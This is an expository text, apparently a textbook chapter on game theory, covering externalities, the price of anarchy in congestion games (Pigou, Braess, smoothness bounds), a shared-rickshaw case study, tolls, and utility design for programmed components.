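A level-k model can fit a wide range of results if we are free to choose the level-0 behaviour and how many people are at each level. Quantal response equilibrium has a similar problem. Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok proved in 2008 that it can fit any behaviour in a single game if we don't restrict the distribution of players' errors. The logit version with a single $\lambda$ is much less flexible, as its failure to reach 96% shows. But *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013), which compares such models on ten sets of experimental data, points out that $\lambda$ depends on the scale of the payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\lambda$ by ten, so an estimate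 from a game with small stakes may not apply to one with large stakes.

The best reply is to estimate the parameters from some games and predict behaviour in others. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, did this on a large scale. They generated 2,416 two-by-two games and collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people, who received no feedback between games. They scored each model on games that they hadn't used to fit it, with 0% for predictions no better than chance and 100% for the accuracy of a neural network trained on the same kind of data:

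| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with noisy choices and risk aversion, same parameters in every game | 82% |
| Level 2 with noise that varies from game to game | 96% |
| Depth of reasoning and noise both vary from game to game | 97% |

The second model has only a few parameters for thousands of games, so its advantage over Nash equilibrium doesn't come from overfitting. The last two are much more flexible because a neural network sets the amount of noise for each game. They were still tested on new games, but a noise level set by a neural network doesn't explain much by itself.

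Zhu and colleagues therefore looked for features of the games that predict the noise. People chose less consistently when a game required more steps of reasoning, when its strategies involved harder trade-offs, or when the players' payoffs were more unequal. In a second experiment with 500 new games, people took longer and were less sure they had chosen well in games that scored higher on an index of these features, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24). Differences in how well people responded to their own beliefs mattered more than differences in how well they predicted others. Nobody received feedback, so these results describe how people play a game they have never seen before, not how they would play after learning.

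## When individual payoffs and system-wide performance diverge

People are sometimes better off when they depart from equilibrium. In one of the Prisoner's Dilemmas from the previous section, each player earns 500 points if both cooperate and 200 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 600 and a lone cooperator 90. If half of a large group cooperates, the average is about 348 points, compared with 200 if everyone plays the dominant strategy and defects.

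Results like this underlie a common criticism of players who each pursue their own payoff. *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation* (Kishor and Niyogi, 2026) describes a tragedy of the commons as a situation in which "selfish, rational users overlook the well-being of the system as a whole". The users in its model send jobs to shared computer servers and overload the fastest ones.

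### What a best response leaves out

Suppose player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$ while the others keep their strategies. The total payoff changes by

$$\bigl[u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s)\bigr] + \sum_{j \ne i} \bigl[u_j(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_j(s)\bigr].$$

Player $i$'s best response depends only on the first bracket, whatever the size of the sum after it. That sum is the effect on everyone else, which economists call an externality.

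In Cournot's duopoly, for example, both firms produce 30 in equilibrium and earn 900 each. If firm 1 produced one unit less, the price would rise by 1, so firm 1 would lose 1 and firm 2 would gain 30. Firm 1 doesn't reduce its output, because the gain would go to its rival.

The buyers aren't players in Cournot's game, but they would lose about 60 from the same cut. The cut would therefore raise the two firms' total but lower the total for firms and buyers together, so we have to decide whose payoffs count before we can say that an equilibrium performs badly.

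The criticism also applies to unselfish players. Mother Theresa and Mother Juanita wanted nothing for themselves, but each ignored the other's city. If every player's payoff were the system-wide total, there would be no externalities to ignore, but the players could still do badly. In Hi-Lo, both players always get the same payoff, yet the worse outcome $(s_2, t_2)$ is an equilibrium because neither player can reach the better one by switching alone.

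The criticism describes equilibrium correctly, since nothing in the definition makes an equilibrium good for the group. But Nash offered equilibrium as an account of what independent players might do, not as a standard for judging the result, so the useful question is how bad the result can be.

### Pareto inefficiency and low totals

Mutual confession in the Prisoner's Dilemma is Pareto inefficient, since both players would be better off if both refused. An outcome can also be Pareto efficient but have a lower total payoff than another outcome. Suppose player I alone chooses between the payoffs (5, 0) and (4, 4), where player I's payoff is listed first. Player I chooses (5, 0), which is Pareto efficient because switching to (4, 4) would make player I worse off, but the total is 5 instead of 8.

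Calling 4, 4 the better outcome assumes that player II's gain of 4 outweighs player I's loss of 1. Finding a Nash equilibrium requires no such comparison, because rescaling one player's payoffs can change which outcome has the higher total but never changes the equilibria. Anyone who criticises an equilibrium for its low total is therefore making an assumption that is not part of the theory.

The assumption is easier to accept for drivers' travel times, which we can at least add up because they are all in minutes. But a minute may matter more to one driver than to another. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, distinguish business travellers, who care most about time, from leisure travellers, who care more about money. The next few examples ignore such differences and count only travel time.

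### Pigou's two roads

The standard first example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Drivers can take either of two roads from one town to another. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes $x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of drivers who use it. There are so many drivers that no single one noticeably changes $x$.

The narrow road never takes more than an hour, so every driver uses it. It then takes exactly 1 hour, and nobody can save time by switching. If only a share $x$ used it, the average time would be

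$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2,$$

which is lowest at $x = ½$, where it is ¾ of an hour. The equilibrium average is 4/3 of this.

A driver who joins the narrow road spends $x$ hours on the trip and adds a total of $x$ hours to the trips of the drivers already there. Joining therefore adds $2x$ hours of travel time, which exceeds the wide road's 1 hour when $x$ is above ½. Drivers consider only their own travel time, so they keep joining until $x$ reaches 1.

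The equilibrium is also Pareto inefficient. If half the drivers moved to the wide road, they would still take an hour, and the other half would take only 30 minutes. If everybody took turns, each driver would average 45 minutes, but on any given day each driver on the wide road would want to switch back.

### Braess's paradox

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that a new road can slow everybody down. Suppose there are two routes from Start to End, one through A and one through B. The roads from Start to A and from B to End are narrow, and take as many hours as the share of drivers on them. The roads from A to End and from Start to B are wide, and always take 1 hour. In equilibrium half the drivers take each route. Now someone builds a road from A to B that takes no time at all:

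| Route | Before, with half on each | After, with everyone on the new road |
|---|---|---|
| Start–A–End | ½ + 1 = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Start–B–End | 1 + ½ = 1.5 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Start–A–B–End | – | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 |

The new route replaces a wide road with a narrow one that never takes longer, so choosing the new route is weakly dominant. Everyone takes it, and every trip now lasts 2 hours. If the drivers all agreed to ignore the new road, each would save half an hour, but a driver who broke the agreement would arrive in 1 hour.

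*How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) reports that Igal Milchtaich proved that the paradox can occur in a two-way network with one start and one end exactly when the network is not *series-parallel*. We can build a series-parallel network by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The road from A to B can't be added this way.

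The same thing can happen without any roads. Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026), in *Cities at Play*, describe a city with two neighbourhoods, each big enough for the whole population. People like a neighbourhood best when it is half full, because an empty one has no shops or schools and a full one is overcrowded. Suppose the city makes a small improvement to the blue neighbourhood, so that life there has these values, with straight lines in between:

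| | Empty | Half full | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue before | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue after | 0.03 | 1.02 | 0.02 |

Before the improvement, half the people live in each neighbourhood and everyone gets a payoff of 1. Afterwards blue is slightly better, so people start to move there. Blue becomes crowded, but red declines just as fast as it empties, so blue always remains slightly better. In the only equilibrium, everyone lives in blue and gets 0.02. Nobody moves back, because the first person to do so would get 0.01.

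This example is deliberately extreme. It requires the two neighbourhoods to get worse at almost exactly the same rate, and everyone to have the same tastes. But it shows that the damage from an externality need not be proportional to the change that caused it.

### The price of anarchy and the price of stability

In 1999 the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed measuring such losses by comparing the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. If $C(s)$ is the total cost to all players, the *price of anarchy* is

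$$\frac{\text{highest } C(s) \text{ in any equilibrium}}{\text{lowest } C(s) \text{ in any outcome}}.$$

The *price of stability* uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. If we measure payoffs rather than costs, we invert both fractions, so that a ratio of 1 always means no loss.

The two measures can differ a lot. Suppose Pigou's roads have only two drivers, so the narrow road takes half an hour for one driver and an hour for two. Both drivers on the narrow road is still an equilibrium. But so is one driver on each road, because the driver on the wide road would gain nothing by switching. Here are the ratios for several games, with average times for the roads and total payoffs for the other two:

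| Game | Best outcome | Best equilibrium | Worst equilibrium | Price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou, many drivers | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Pigou, two drivers | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Braess, with the new road | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Hi-Lo | 20 | 20 | 1.82 | 1 | 11 |

The worst equilibrium of Hi-Lo is the mixed one, in which each player chooses the better strategy with probability only 1/11. When the price of stability is 1, the players' only problem is reaching the right equilibrium, and someone who could suggest it to them might solve that problem, though a suggestion wouldn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

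Researchers usually want a guarantee for a whole class of games. The price of anarchy of a class is the highest ratio that its games can reach or approach.

### Why the ratio is at most 4/3

Pigou's and Braess's roads both have a ratio of 4/3. In 2002 Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that no road network, however large, can have a higher ratio if there are very many small drivers and every road has an affine cost, meaning that its travel time is $\ell_e(x) = a_e x + b_e$, with neither $a_e$ nor $b_e$ negative.

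A short proof compares the equilibrium traffic $f_e$ on each road $e$ with the traffic $g_e$ in any other pattern:

1. In equilibrium everyone is on a fastest route. If travel times stayed fixed at their equilibrium values, no other pattern could have a lower total:

$$\sum_e f_e\, \ell_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\, \ell_e(f_e).$$

2. Each term on the right is equal to $g_e\, \ell_e(g_e) + a_e g_e (f_e - g_e)$.
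3. The product $g_e(f_e - g_e)$ is largest when $g_e$ is half of $f_e$, so it is at most $f_e^2/4$. Since $b_e$ isn't negative, $a_e f_e^2$ is at most $f_e\, \ell_e(f_e)$.
4. Adding up over all roads gives $C(f) \le C(g) + ¼\, C(f)$, and therefore $C(f) \le \tfrac43\, C(g)$.

In Pigou's example, with the best pattern as $g$, every step holds with equality.

Losses can be larger when delay rises more steeply with traffic. In traffic models, including the one Shilov and colleagues use, delay often grows with the fourth power of traffic. If the delay on Pigou's narrow road is $x^4$ instead of $x$, the ratio rises to about 2.15. As Cheng and Jiang note, two parallel roads are enough to reach the worst-case ratio for polynomial delays of any given degree, so no network with fourth-power delays has a higher ratio.

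For queues, the price of anarchy may have no upper limit. Suppose a server takes $1/(1.01 - x)$ seconds per job when a share $x$ of all jobs goes there, and the alternative always takes 100 seconds. Everyone uses the server, which then takes 100 seconds too. Sending 9% of the jobs to the alternative would cut the server's time to 10 seconds and the average to about 18. The price of anarchy can be larger the closer the server is to its capacity. Kishor and Niyogi study a model in which a finite number of users divide their jobs among several servers, and prove that the price of anarchy has no upper limit there either. They also show that the users never spread their jobs over more servers than would be best for everyone.

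### From 4/3 to 5/2

With a finite number of players, each player's choice affects the costs, and the bound for affine costs rises to 5/2. This setting is a *congestion game*, in which each player chooses a set of resources, such as the roads on a route, and the cost of a resource depends on how many players use it.

Roughgarden showed that many proofs of such bounds have the same structure. He called a game $(\lambda, \mu)$-*smooth* if these two constants satisfy the following condition, whichever outcomes $s$ and $s^*$ we compare:

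$$\lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s) \ge \sum_i c_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}).$$

For the sum on the right, each player in turn switches alone from $s$ to their part in $s^*$, and we add up what these players would pay. If $s$ is an equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so this sum is at least $C(s)$. Therefore

$$C(s) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{C(s)}{C(s^*)} \le \frac{\lambda}{1 - \mu}.$$

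For affine costs, $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$ work, which gives (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. To check this, consider a resource that $x$ players use in $s$ and $y$ players use in $s^*$. A player who switches to it alone will share it with at most $x$ others, so the $y$ players who would use it in $s^*$ face a load of at most $x + 1$ each. If its cost equals its number of users, we need

$$y(x + 1) \le \tfrac53 y^2 + \tfrac13 x^2.$$

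Multiplying by 3 and rearranging gives $x^2 - 3xy + 5y^2 - 3y \ge 0$. For $y = 0$ the left side is $x^2$, which is never negative. For $y = 1$ it is $(x-1)(x-2)$, which is never negative when $x$ is a whole number. For $y \ge 2$ the quadratic in $x$ has no real roots, so it is always positive. The inequality still holds after multiplying the cost by a positive number or adding a fixed cost $b \ge 0$.

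The case $y = 1$ also shows how to build a game that reaches the bound. We need resources that one player uses in the best outcome, and one or two use in equilibrium. Piliouras and colleagues describe a game of this kind with three players and six resources, each of which costs every user an amount equal to its number of users:

| | Efficient choice | Inefficient choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1** | A1, B1 | A2, B2, B3 |
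| **Player 2** | A2, B2 | A3, B3, B1 |
| **Player 3** | A3, B3 | A1, B1, B2 |

If everyone makes the efficient choice, nobody shares a resource and each player's cost is 2. If everyone makes the inefficient choice, each player's cost is 1 for an A resource and 2 for each of two shared B resources, or 5 in total. A player who then switches alone to the efficient choice would share one resource with one other player and another resource with two others, for a cost of 2 + 3 = 5. Nobody gains by switching, so the inefficient outcome is an equilibrium, and its total cost is 5/2 times the minimum.

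The smoothness bound holds for mixed, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as well as pure ones, because the argument only requires comparing each player's cost with the cost of switching to one fixed alternative, $s_i^*$. The bound is therefore useful when players are still learning, since many learning rules lead at least to coarse correlated equilibria.

But a ratio of 5/2 can be a weak guarantee. Suppose $N$ players choose between two identical machines, and each player's cost is the number of players on their machine. The worst outcome is for everyone to choose the same machine, which makes the total cost twice the optimum when $N$ is even. Every outcome is therefore within the bound. Piliouras and colleagues point out that each player in the crowd has a cost of $N$, but could have tossed a coin to choose a machine and had an average cost of $(N+1)/2$, whatever the others did.

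### How likely are the worst cases?

In the three-player game, each player in the bad equilibrium has a cost of 5 and would still have a cost of 5 after switching. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* that, for a broad class of congestion games, every player is similarly indifferent between their equilibrium choice and their part in the best outcome whenever an equilibrium reaches the highest ratio in the class.

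They also study what happens when players do have something to lose by switching. Let $S$ be the total extra cost that players would face by each switching alone to the best outcome, as a share of the total cost in equilibrium. The sum in the smoothness argument is then $(1 + S)\,C(s)$ instead of at least $C(s)$, so the bound becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - \mu + S}.$$

For affine costs, $S = 0.1$ lowers the bound from 2.5 to about 2.17. Hill and colleagues improve on this formula for some games. They conclude that the worst cases need fine-tuning and are probably rare.

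Piliouras and colleagues argue that players who learn would avoid these equilibria. Let $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the probabilities that players 2 and 3 choose efficiently. Player 1's expected cost is $5 + q_2$ for the inefficient choice and $5 - q_2 - 2q_3$ for the efficient one. The efficient choice is better unless both probabilities are zero, when the costs are equal, so it is weakly dominant. The bad equilibrium therefore depends on players using weakly dominated strategies, as does the auction equilibrium in which a bidder wins by bidding far above their value.

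In another standard four-player example, the inefficient choices are not weakly dominated, but the equilibrium is still unstable. Under a broad class of smooth learning rules, almost no starting point leads to it.

A small change to the costs breaks the tie but leaves most of the inefficiency. Suppose the efficient choice in the three-player game costs each player an extra 0.1. The bad equilibrium is now strict, since switching raises a player's cost from 5 to 5.1, and the ratio is still 5/2.1, or about 2.4. But a player will stay there only as long as the probabilities they assign to each of the other two choosing efficiently add up to less than 5%.

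These arguments don't apply to every inefficient equilibrium. Pigou's drivers are also indifferent, since both roads take an hour, but their inefficient choice, the narrow road, is weakly dominant. If the wide road takes 1.1 hours, the drivers strictly prefer the narrow road and the ratio is still about 1.25. Fragility is therefore a reason to doubt that the bound of 5/2 describes typical congestion games, but equilibria can still be inefficient.

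### Adding a constant

The proofs of both bounds assume that $b_e$ is never negative. Piliouras and colleagues object that realistic costs can violate this assumption while staying positive. Suppose a machine takes 1 second per job and needs 1 second to reset between jobs. Running $x$ jobs then takes $2x - 1$ seconds, which is positive for one or more jobs even though $b_e$ is −1.

Without the assumption, the price of anarchy has no upper bound. Suppose two players each choose between two identical machines, and the cost to each player on a machine with $x$ players is $99x - 98$. A player then pays 1 alone and 100 when sharing. The players can use different machines and pay 1 each, but there is also an equilibrium in which each picks a machine by tossing a fair coin. They then share a machine half the time and pay 50.5 each on average, which is 50.5 times the minimum. Raising the cost of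 sharing increases this ratio without limit.

Piliouras and colleagues treat the sign of $b_e$ as a notational detail. That seems only partly right, because if $b_e$ isn't negative, doubling the number of users can at most double the cost, which limits the harm congestion can do.

Their stronger point is that the ratio can change when nothing the players care about does. In the following game the numbers are costs, so players want low ones:

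| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

The game has two pure equilibria, one in which each player's cost is 1 and another in which it is 2. Both are strict, so learning can lead to either. If players start from random mixed strategies and follow a standard learning rule, they reach the worse equilibrium about 26% of the time, which makes the average cost about 1.26 times the optimum.

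Subtracting 0.99 from every cost doesn't change the players' choices, the equilibria or the 26%. But the two equilibria now cost 0.01 and 1.01 per player, so the worse one costs 101 times as much as the better, and the average is about 27 times the optimum. Averaging over starting points deals with unstable equilibria, but the resulting ratio still changes when a constant is subtracted from every cost.

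### An invariant version

Shilov and colleagues illustrate the same complaint with a road that everyone has to use before choosing a route. If we add a 9-hour drive to the start of both of Pigou's roads, the average trip takes 10 hours at equilibrium and 9.75 at the optimum. The ratio falls from 1.33 to 1.03, although the drivers waste as much time as before.

They solve this by measuring savings instead of costs. Each traveller $i$ has a reservation cost $c_i^{\max}$, above which they would rather stay at home, and saves $c_i^{\max} - c_i(s)$ by travelling. Adding a constant to both costs leaves the difference unchanged. The *invariant price of anarchy* is the best possible welfare divided by the welfare in the worst equilibrium, where welfare is some combination of these savings.

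How to combine them depends on what we are willing to compare. If an hour or a franc saved counts the same for everyone, we can add the savings up. If we can't compare people's units at all, we can multiply the savings together. Doubling one person's numbers then doubles the product in every outcome, so the ratio stays the same. If we care only about the person who saves least, we can use the smallest saving. For Pigou's roads with a reservation cost of 2 hours, the choice makes a large difference:

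| Welfare measure | Equilibrium | Best outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average saving | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean, from the product | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| Smallest saving | 1 | 1 | 1 |

By the last measure there is no inefficiency at all, because someone always has to spend an hour on the road.

The measured effect of a policy can also depend on which measure we use. In an example with two travellers, Shilov and colleagues find that a toll raises the ratio from 1.055 to 1.086 if we add savings, but lowers it from 1.134 to 1.057 if we multiply them. In their model of Zurich's road network, with 14,178 trips, the toll with the greatest inefficiency also depends on the measure.

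The invariant version makes the comparison between people explicit, which is better than hiding it in a total. But it requires reservation costs, which are hard to observe. If Pigou's drivers would stay at home when the trip takes more than 1.5 hours, rather than 2, the first ratio rises from 1.25 to 1.5. If the only concern is that an arbitrary constant affects the ratio, it may be simpler to report the loss itself, which is a quarter of an hour per driver regardless of how long it takes to drive to the start.

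### Players who are only close to equilibrium

Real drivers don't notice every small difference in travel time. Cheng and Jiang study *approximate equilibria*, in which each driver's route takes at most $1 + \varepsilon$ times as long as the fastest one. They ask how far the total travel time in an approximate equilibrium can be from its value in an exact one.

Suppose drivers pass through ten copies of Pigou's network in a row. In equilibrium they take the narrow road every time, and the trip takes 10 hours. Now suppose each driver takes the wide road once, a tenth of them at each stage. Every narrow road then takes 0.9 hours, so the trip takes 9 × 0.9 + 1 = 9.1 hours. A driver who took only narrow roads would need 9 hours. Each driver's trip is therefore about 1% longer than the fastest route, but 9% shorter than in equilibrium.

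In general, for a small tolerance $\varepsilon$ and polynomial costs of degree $d$, the total cost can rise or fall by a fraction of up to about $\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$. With affine costs and a tolerance of 1%, the change can be roughly 10%. The limits are tighter for series-parallel networks, where the total can fall by a fraction of at most about $h\varepsilon$ and rise by at most $\varepsilon$ if no route has more than $h$ roads. A navigation app could use drivers' tolerance to shorten everyone's trip, but drivers' small mistakes could also add up to longer trips.

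Players who are far from equilibrium can do much worse than the price of anarchy implies. Suppose many drivers choose between two identical roads, each of which takes $x^p$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the drivers use it. In equilibrium, half the drivers use each road, which is also the best outcome. But if they all react strongly to yesterday's traffic, almost everyone may crowd onto one road today and the other tomorrow. Piliouras and colleagues prove that a common learning rule leads to this alternation if its steps are too large. As the steps grow, the average time approaches $2^p$ times the optimum, or 16 times when $p = 4$.

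### Shared rickshaws in Nalasopara

Worst-case ratios don't show how much real systems lose. *Informal and Privatized Transit* (Jalota and Tsao, 2026) estimates this loss for Nalasopara in India, where shared auto-rickshaws carry passengers between a railway station and the surrounding neighbourhoods. Fares are fixed, and drivers choose among 18 routes. A driver who joins a profitable route may take passengers whom other drivers would have carried anyway, while people on less profitable routes wait longer or walk.

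In this model, the drivers' total profit in equilibrium is always at least half of the maximum possible. The number of passengers carried can fall further below its maximum, depending on how much profit per passenger varies between routes. In Nalasopara, the most profitable route earns three times as much per passenger as the least profitable, so the maximum number of passengers is at most 1 + 3 = 4 times the number carried in equilibrium.

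Jalota and Tsao set the model's parameters using local fares and trip times, census data and estimates of drivers' expenses. They then computed the equilibrium and the best allocation for different numbers of drivers during the evening peak:

| | Worst-case ratio | Typical ratio with up to 1,300 drivers | Loss in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total profit | 2 | 1.1–1.3 | 9–23% |
| Passengers served | 4 | 1.1–1.4 | 9–29% |

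The losses are well below the worst case, but they aren't small. Of about 90,000 potential passengers, as many as 26,000 whom a better allocation would have served could be left without a ride at equilibrium.

These figures come from a calibrated model, since nobody has observed the same drivers under central coordination. The number of drivers is also uncertain. Jalota and Tsao think 750 to 1,250 is plausible, because the model then predicts profits close to what drivers report. With more than about 1,300 drivers, both ratios fall towards 1, because there are enough rickshaws to carry everyone even if the drivers choose their own routes.

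## Changing the payoffs so that self-interest serves the system

A player's best response depends on the player's own payoffs and not on the other players' payoffs. Anyone who can change a player's own payoffs, for example by charging a toll, can change the equilibrium without asking the players to be less selfish. This is the main reply to the criticism that self-interested players neglect the system as a whole.

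### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

When a share $x$ of the drivers use Pigou's narrow road, each spends $x$ hours on it and adds a total of $x$ hours to other people's trips. If each driver on that road must also pay a toll worth $x$ hours, the time and toll together are worth $2x$ hours, compared with 1 hour on the wide road. Drivers are then indifferent at $x = ½$, so half of them take each road and the average trip takes 45 minutes, which is the lowest possible average.

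For a road with travel time $\ell(x)$, the *marginal-cost toll* is $x\,\ell'(x)$, because one more driver delays each of the $x$ others by $\ell'(x)$. Time and toll together come to

$$\ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x) = \frac{d}{dx}\bigl[x\,\ell(x)\bigr],$$

which is how fast the total travel time on the road grows with traffic. Drivers who pay the toll therefore choose the route that adds least to the total. If $x\,\ell(x)$ is convex on every road, no other pattern of traffic can have a lower total.

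The toll alone doesn't make any of Pigou's drivers better off. Those on the wide road still take an hour, and those on the narrow road save half an hour but pay a toll worth half an hour. The whole gain is in the revenue, which is worth 15 minutes per driver. The planner can give every driver an equal share of it, whichever road they take.

A toll can also persuade some people not to travel. In an example from *Congestion Games with Heterogeneous Valuations* (2026), a single road takes $x$ hours when a fraction $x$ of the population uses it, and people's values for the trip are spread evenly between 0 and 1 hour. Without a toll, the half who value the trip most travel. The marginal-cost toll adds the equivalent of another $x$ hours to each trip, for a total of $2x$, so only the top third travel. Total value minus total travel time rises from 1/8 to 1/6, the maximum.

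### What the planner must know

*Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) defines the toll as a fixed charge, calculated at the optimal level of traffic. To set it, the planner must work out that optimum in advance, which requires knowing how many people want to travel and where. Setting a toll that changes with traffic requires knowing only the current traffic on each road and how steeply delay there rises with traffic.

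The planner must also convert hours into money. Suppose the planner thinks an hour is worth $20 to every driver, and charges either a fixed $10 or a variable toll of $20 times $x$. If the estimate is wrong, Pigou's roads perform as follows:

| True value of an hour | Average trip, fixed toll | Average trip, variable toll |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 minutes | 46.7 minutes |
| $20 | 45 minutes | 45 minutes |
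| $40 | 48.8 minutes | 46.7 minutes |

If an hour is worth only $10 to drivers, the fixed toll empties the narrow road and the average trip is as long as with no toll. The variable toll falls as drivers leave, so overestimating the value of their time does much less harm.

The problem is harder when drivers value time differently. *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum* (2025) proposes tolls for a planner who sees only the total traffic on each road, but it assumes the planner knows the different values of time and how common each is.

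### Payoffs equal to marginal contributions

The same idea works outside traffic. Let $G(s)$ be the total that the designer wants to maximise, and let $G(s_{-i})$ be what the total would be if player $i$ were absent and the others kept their strategies. Player $i$'s *marginal contribution* is

$$u_i(s) = G(s) - G(s_{-i}).$$

In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, Wolpert and Tumer (2011) call this the "wonderful life" utility, after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees what the world would be like if he had never existed.

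The second term doesn't depend on player $i$'s strategy, so if player $i$ switches from $s_i$ to $t_i$,

$$u_i(t_i, s_{-i}) - u_i(s) = G(t_i, s_{-i}) - G(s).$$

Any change that raises a player's own payoff therefore raises the total by the same amount. At the best outcome, no change can raise the total, so no player can gain by switching, and the best outcome is an equilibrium. In a finite game, players who take turns making profitable switches must also reach some pure equilibrium, because the total can't rise forever.

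Wolpert and Tumer describe a version of Braess's paradox with six travellers and two routes, each made up of a narrow road and a wide road. With $x$ users, the cost to each user is $10x$ on a narrow road and $50 + x$ on a wide one. A new road, with cost $10 + x$, then lets travellers use both narrow roads and skip the wide ones. Before it opens, three travellers take each route, and each has a cost of 83. The first traveller to switch to the new road lowers their own cost to 81 but raises the total cost from 498 to 524. In the new equilibrium, everyone's cost is 92. If each traveller's payoff were their marginal contribution to the system, the first switch would lower the switcher's payoff by 26, the amount it adds to the total cost, so nobody would make it.

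Giving every player the whole total would create the same incentives, but in a large system players would struggle to learn from a total that depends on everybody. If 100 other players each add independent random variation with a standard deviation of 1, the total varies by about 10, which would hide the effect of a choice that changes it by 1. Subtracting $G(s_{-i})$ removes much of this noise.

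Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated data networks in which routers with wonderful life utilities learned from experience where to send their packets. Networks using the standard approach, which sends packets along the path with the lowest current cost, had costs up to 32% higher. The learning routers almost always avoided Braess's paradox, although they had less information about the state of the network and only a rough approximation of their marginal contributions.

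### Worse equilibria can remain

Marginal-contribution payoffs make the best outcome an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. Suppose camera 1 can watch door A or B, and camera 2 can watch door A or C. Watching the doors is worth 10, 9 and 1 respectively, and a second camera on the same door adds nothing. The marginal contributions are:

| | Camera 2 watches A | Camera 2 watches C |
|---|---|---|
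| **Camera 1 watches A** | 0, 0 | 10, 1 |
| **Camera 1 watches B** | 9, 10 | 9, 1 |

The best outcome is (B, A), with a total of 19. But (A, C) is also a strict equilibrium, with a total of only 11. To get from (A, C) to (B, A), both cameras have to move, and whichever moves first lowers the total.

With values closer to 10, 10 and 0, the worse equilibrium would secure barely more than half the best total. It can't do worse than half in any problem with diminishing returns, where an addition is worth less when more is already in place and never lowers the total. Adrian Vetta proved this for a broader class of games in 2002. For marginal contributions, the argument is:

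1. In equilibrium, no player $i$ would gain by switching to their part in the best outcome. Their payoff is therefore at least what that part would add to the equilibrium if they also kept their current strategy.
2. Summed over all players, these additions are at least the best total minus the equilibrium total.
3. With diminishing returns, the players' marginal contributions add up to at most the equilibrium total.
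4. The equilibrium total is therefore at least the best total minus itself, and so at least half the best total.

### People and programmed components

A city that charges tolls has to work with its drivers' existing preferences. If it sets the toll by asking drivers how much an hour of their time is worth, they have a reason to understate it. *Mechanism design* is the study of how to choose the rules of a game when players have private information, such as the value of their time. Chremos and Malikopoulos trace the theory to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize for it with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson.

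Maskin gives the example of two children sharing a cake. If an adult cuts it in half, one child may think the other's piece is bigger. If one child cuts and the other chooses, each can make sure of getting what they consider at least half, and the adult doesn't need to know how either child sees the cake.

Alpcan, Boche and Naik (2010), in *A Unified Mechanism Design Framework for Networked Systems*, want a mechanism to meet three criteria: the outcome is good by the designer's measure, each player has an interest in choosing it, and nobody gains by misrepresenting their preferences. They note that many theorems show such goals can't be met in general. Their mechanisms meet all three, in some cases only approximately, under assumptions such as smooth utility functions and a single equilibrium.

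The second-price auction meets these criteria by making each bidder's profit equal to their marginal contribution. If the winner values the item at $v$ and the next-highest bidder values it at $m$, the winner's presence raises the value that the item creates from $m$ to $v$. This increase, $v - m$, is also the winner's profit.

A programmed component, such as a security camera, has no preferences to discover, so the designer can choose its utility function freely. Paccagnan (2018), in *Distributed control and game design*, separates systems of self-interested agents from systems of cooperative components that need local decision rules. For such components, "self-interest" only means that each one maximises the function it was given, so the complaint that players are egoists doesn't apply. Game theory is then a tool for designing an algorithm. An equilibrium is a point where the algorithm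 can stop, and the price of anarchy bounds how bad that point can be.

### Optimising the utilities

If the designer can choose any utility function, marginal contributions may not be the best choice. Suppose a camera gets the full value of a door it watches alone and half the value of a door it shares. In the example above, camera 2 now gets 5 from sharing door A and 1 from watching door C, so it moves to A. This lowers the total from 11 to 10, but camera 1 then moves to door B, which raises the total to 19. Camera 1 at B and camera 2 at A is now the only equilibrium.

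With two cameras, half credit guarantees at least two thirds of the best total, compared with half for marginal contributions. However, the best outcome may no longer be an equilibrium. If camera 1 could watch only door A, and door C were worth 4, camera 2 would choose to share door A because it would earn 5 there. The total would then be 10, when 14 was possible.

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, show how to find the utilities with the best worst-case guarantee. The designer knows how the value of a resource depends on the number of agents using it, but not which resources there will be or which ones each agent can choose. With $n$ agents, the problem is a linear program with only $n + 1$ unknowns, which are the guarantee itself and the credit an agent gets when $1, 2, \dots, n$ agents share a resource. The number of constraints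 grows in proportion to $n^2$.

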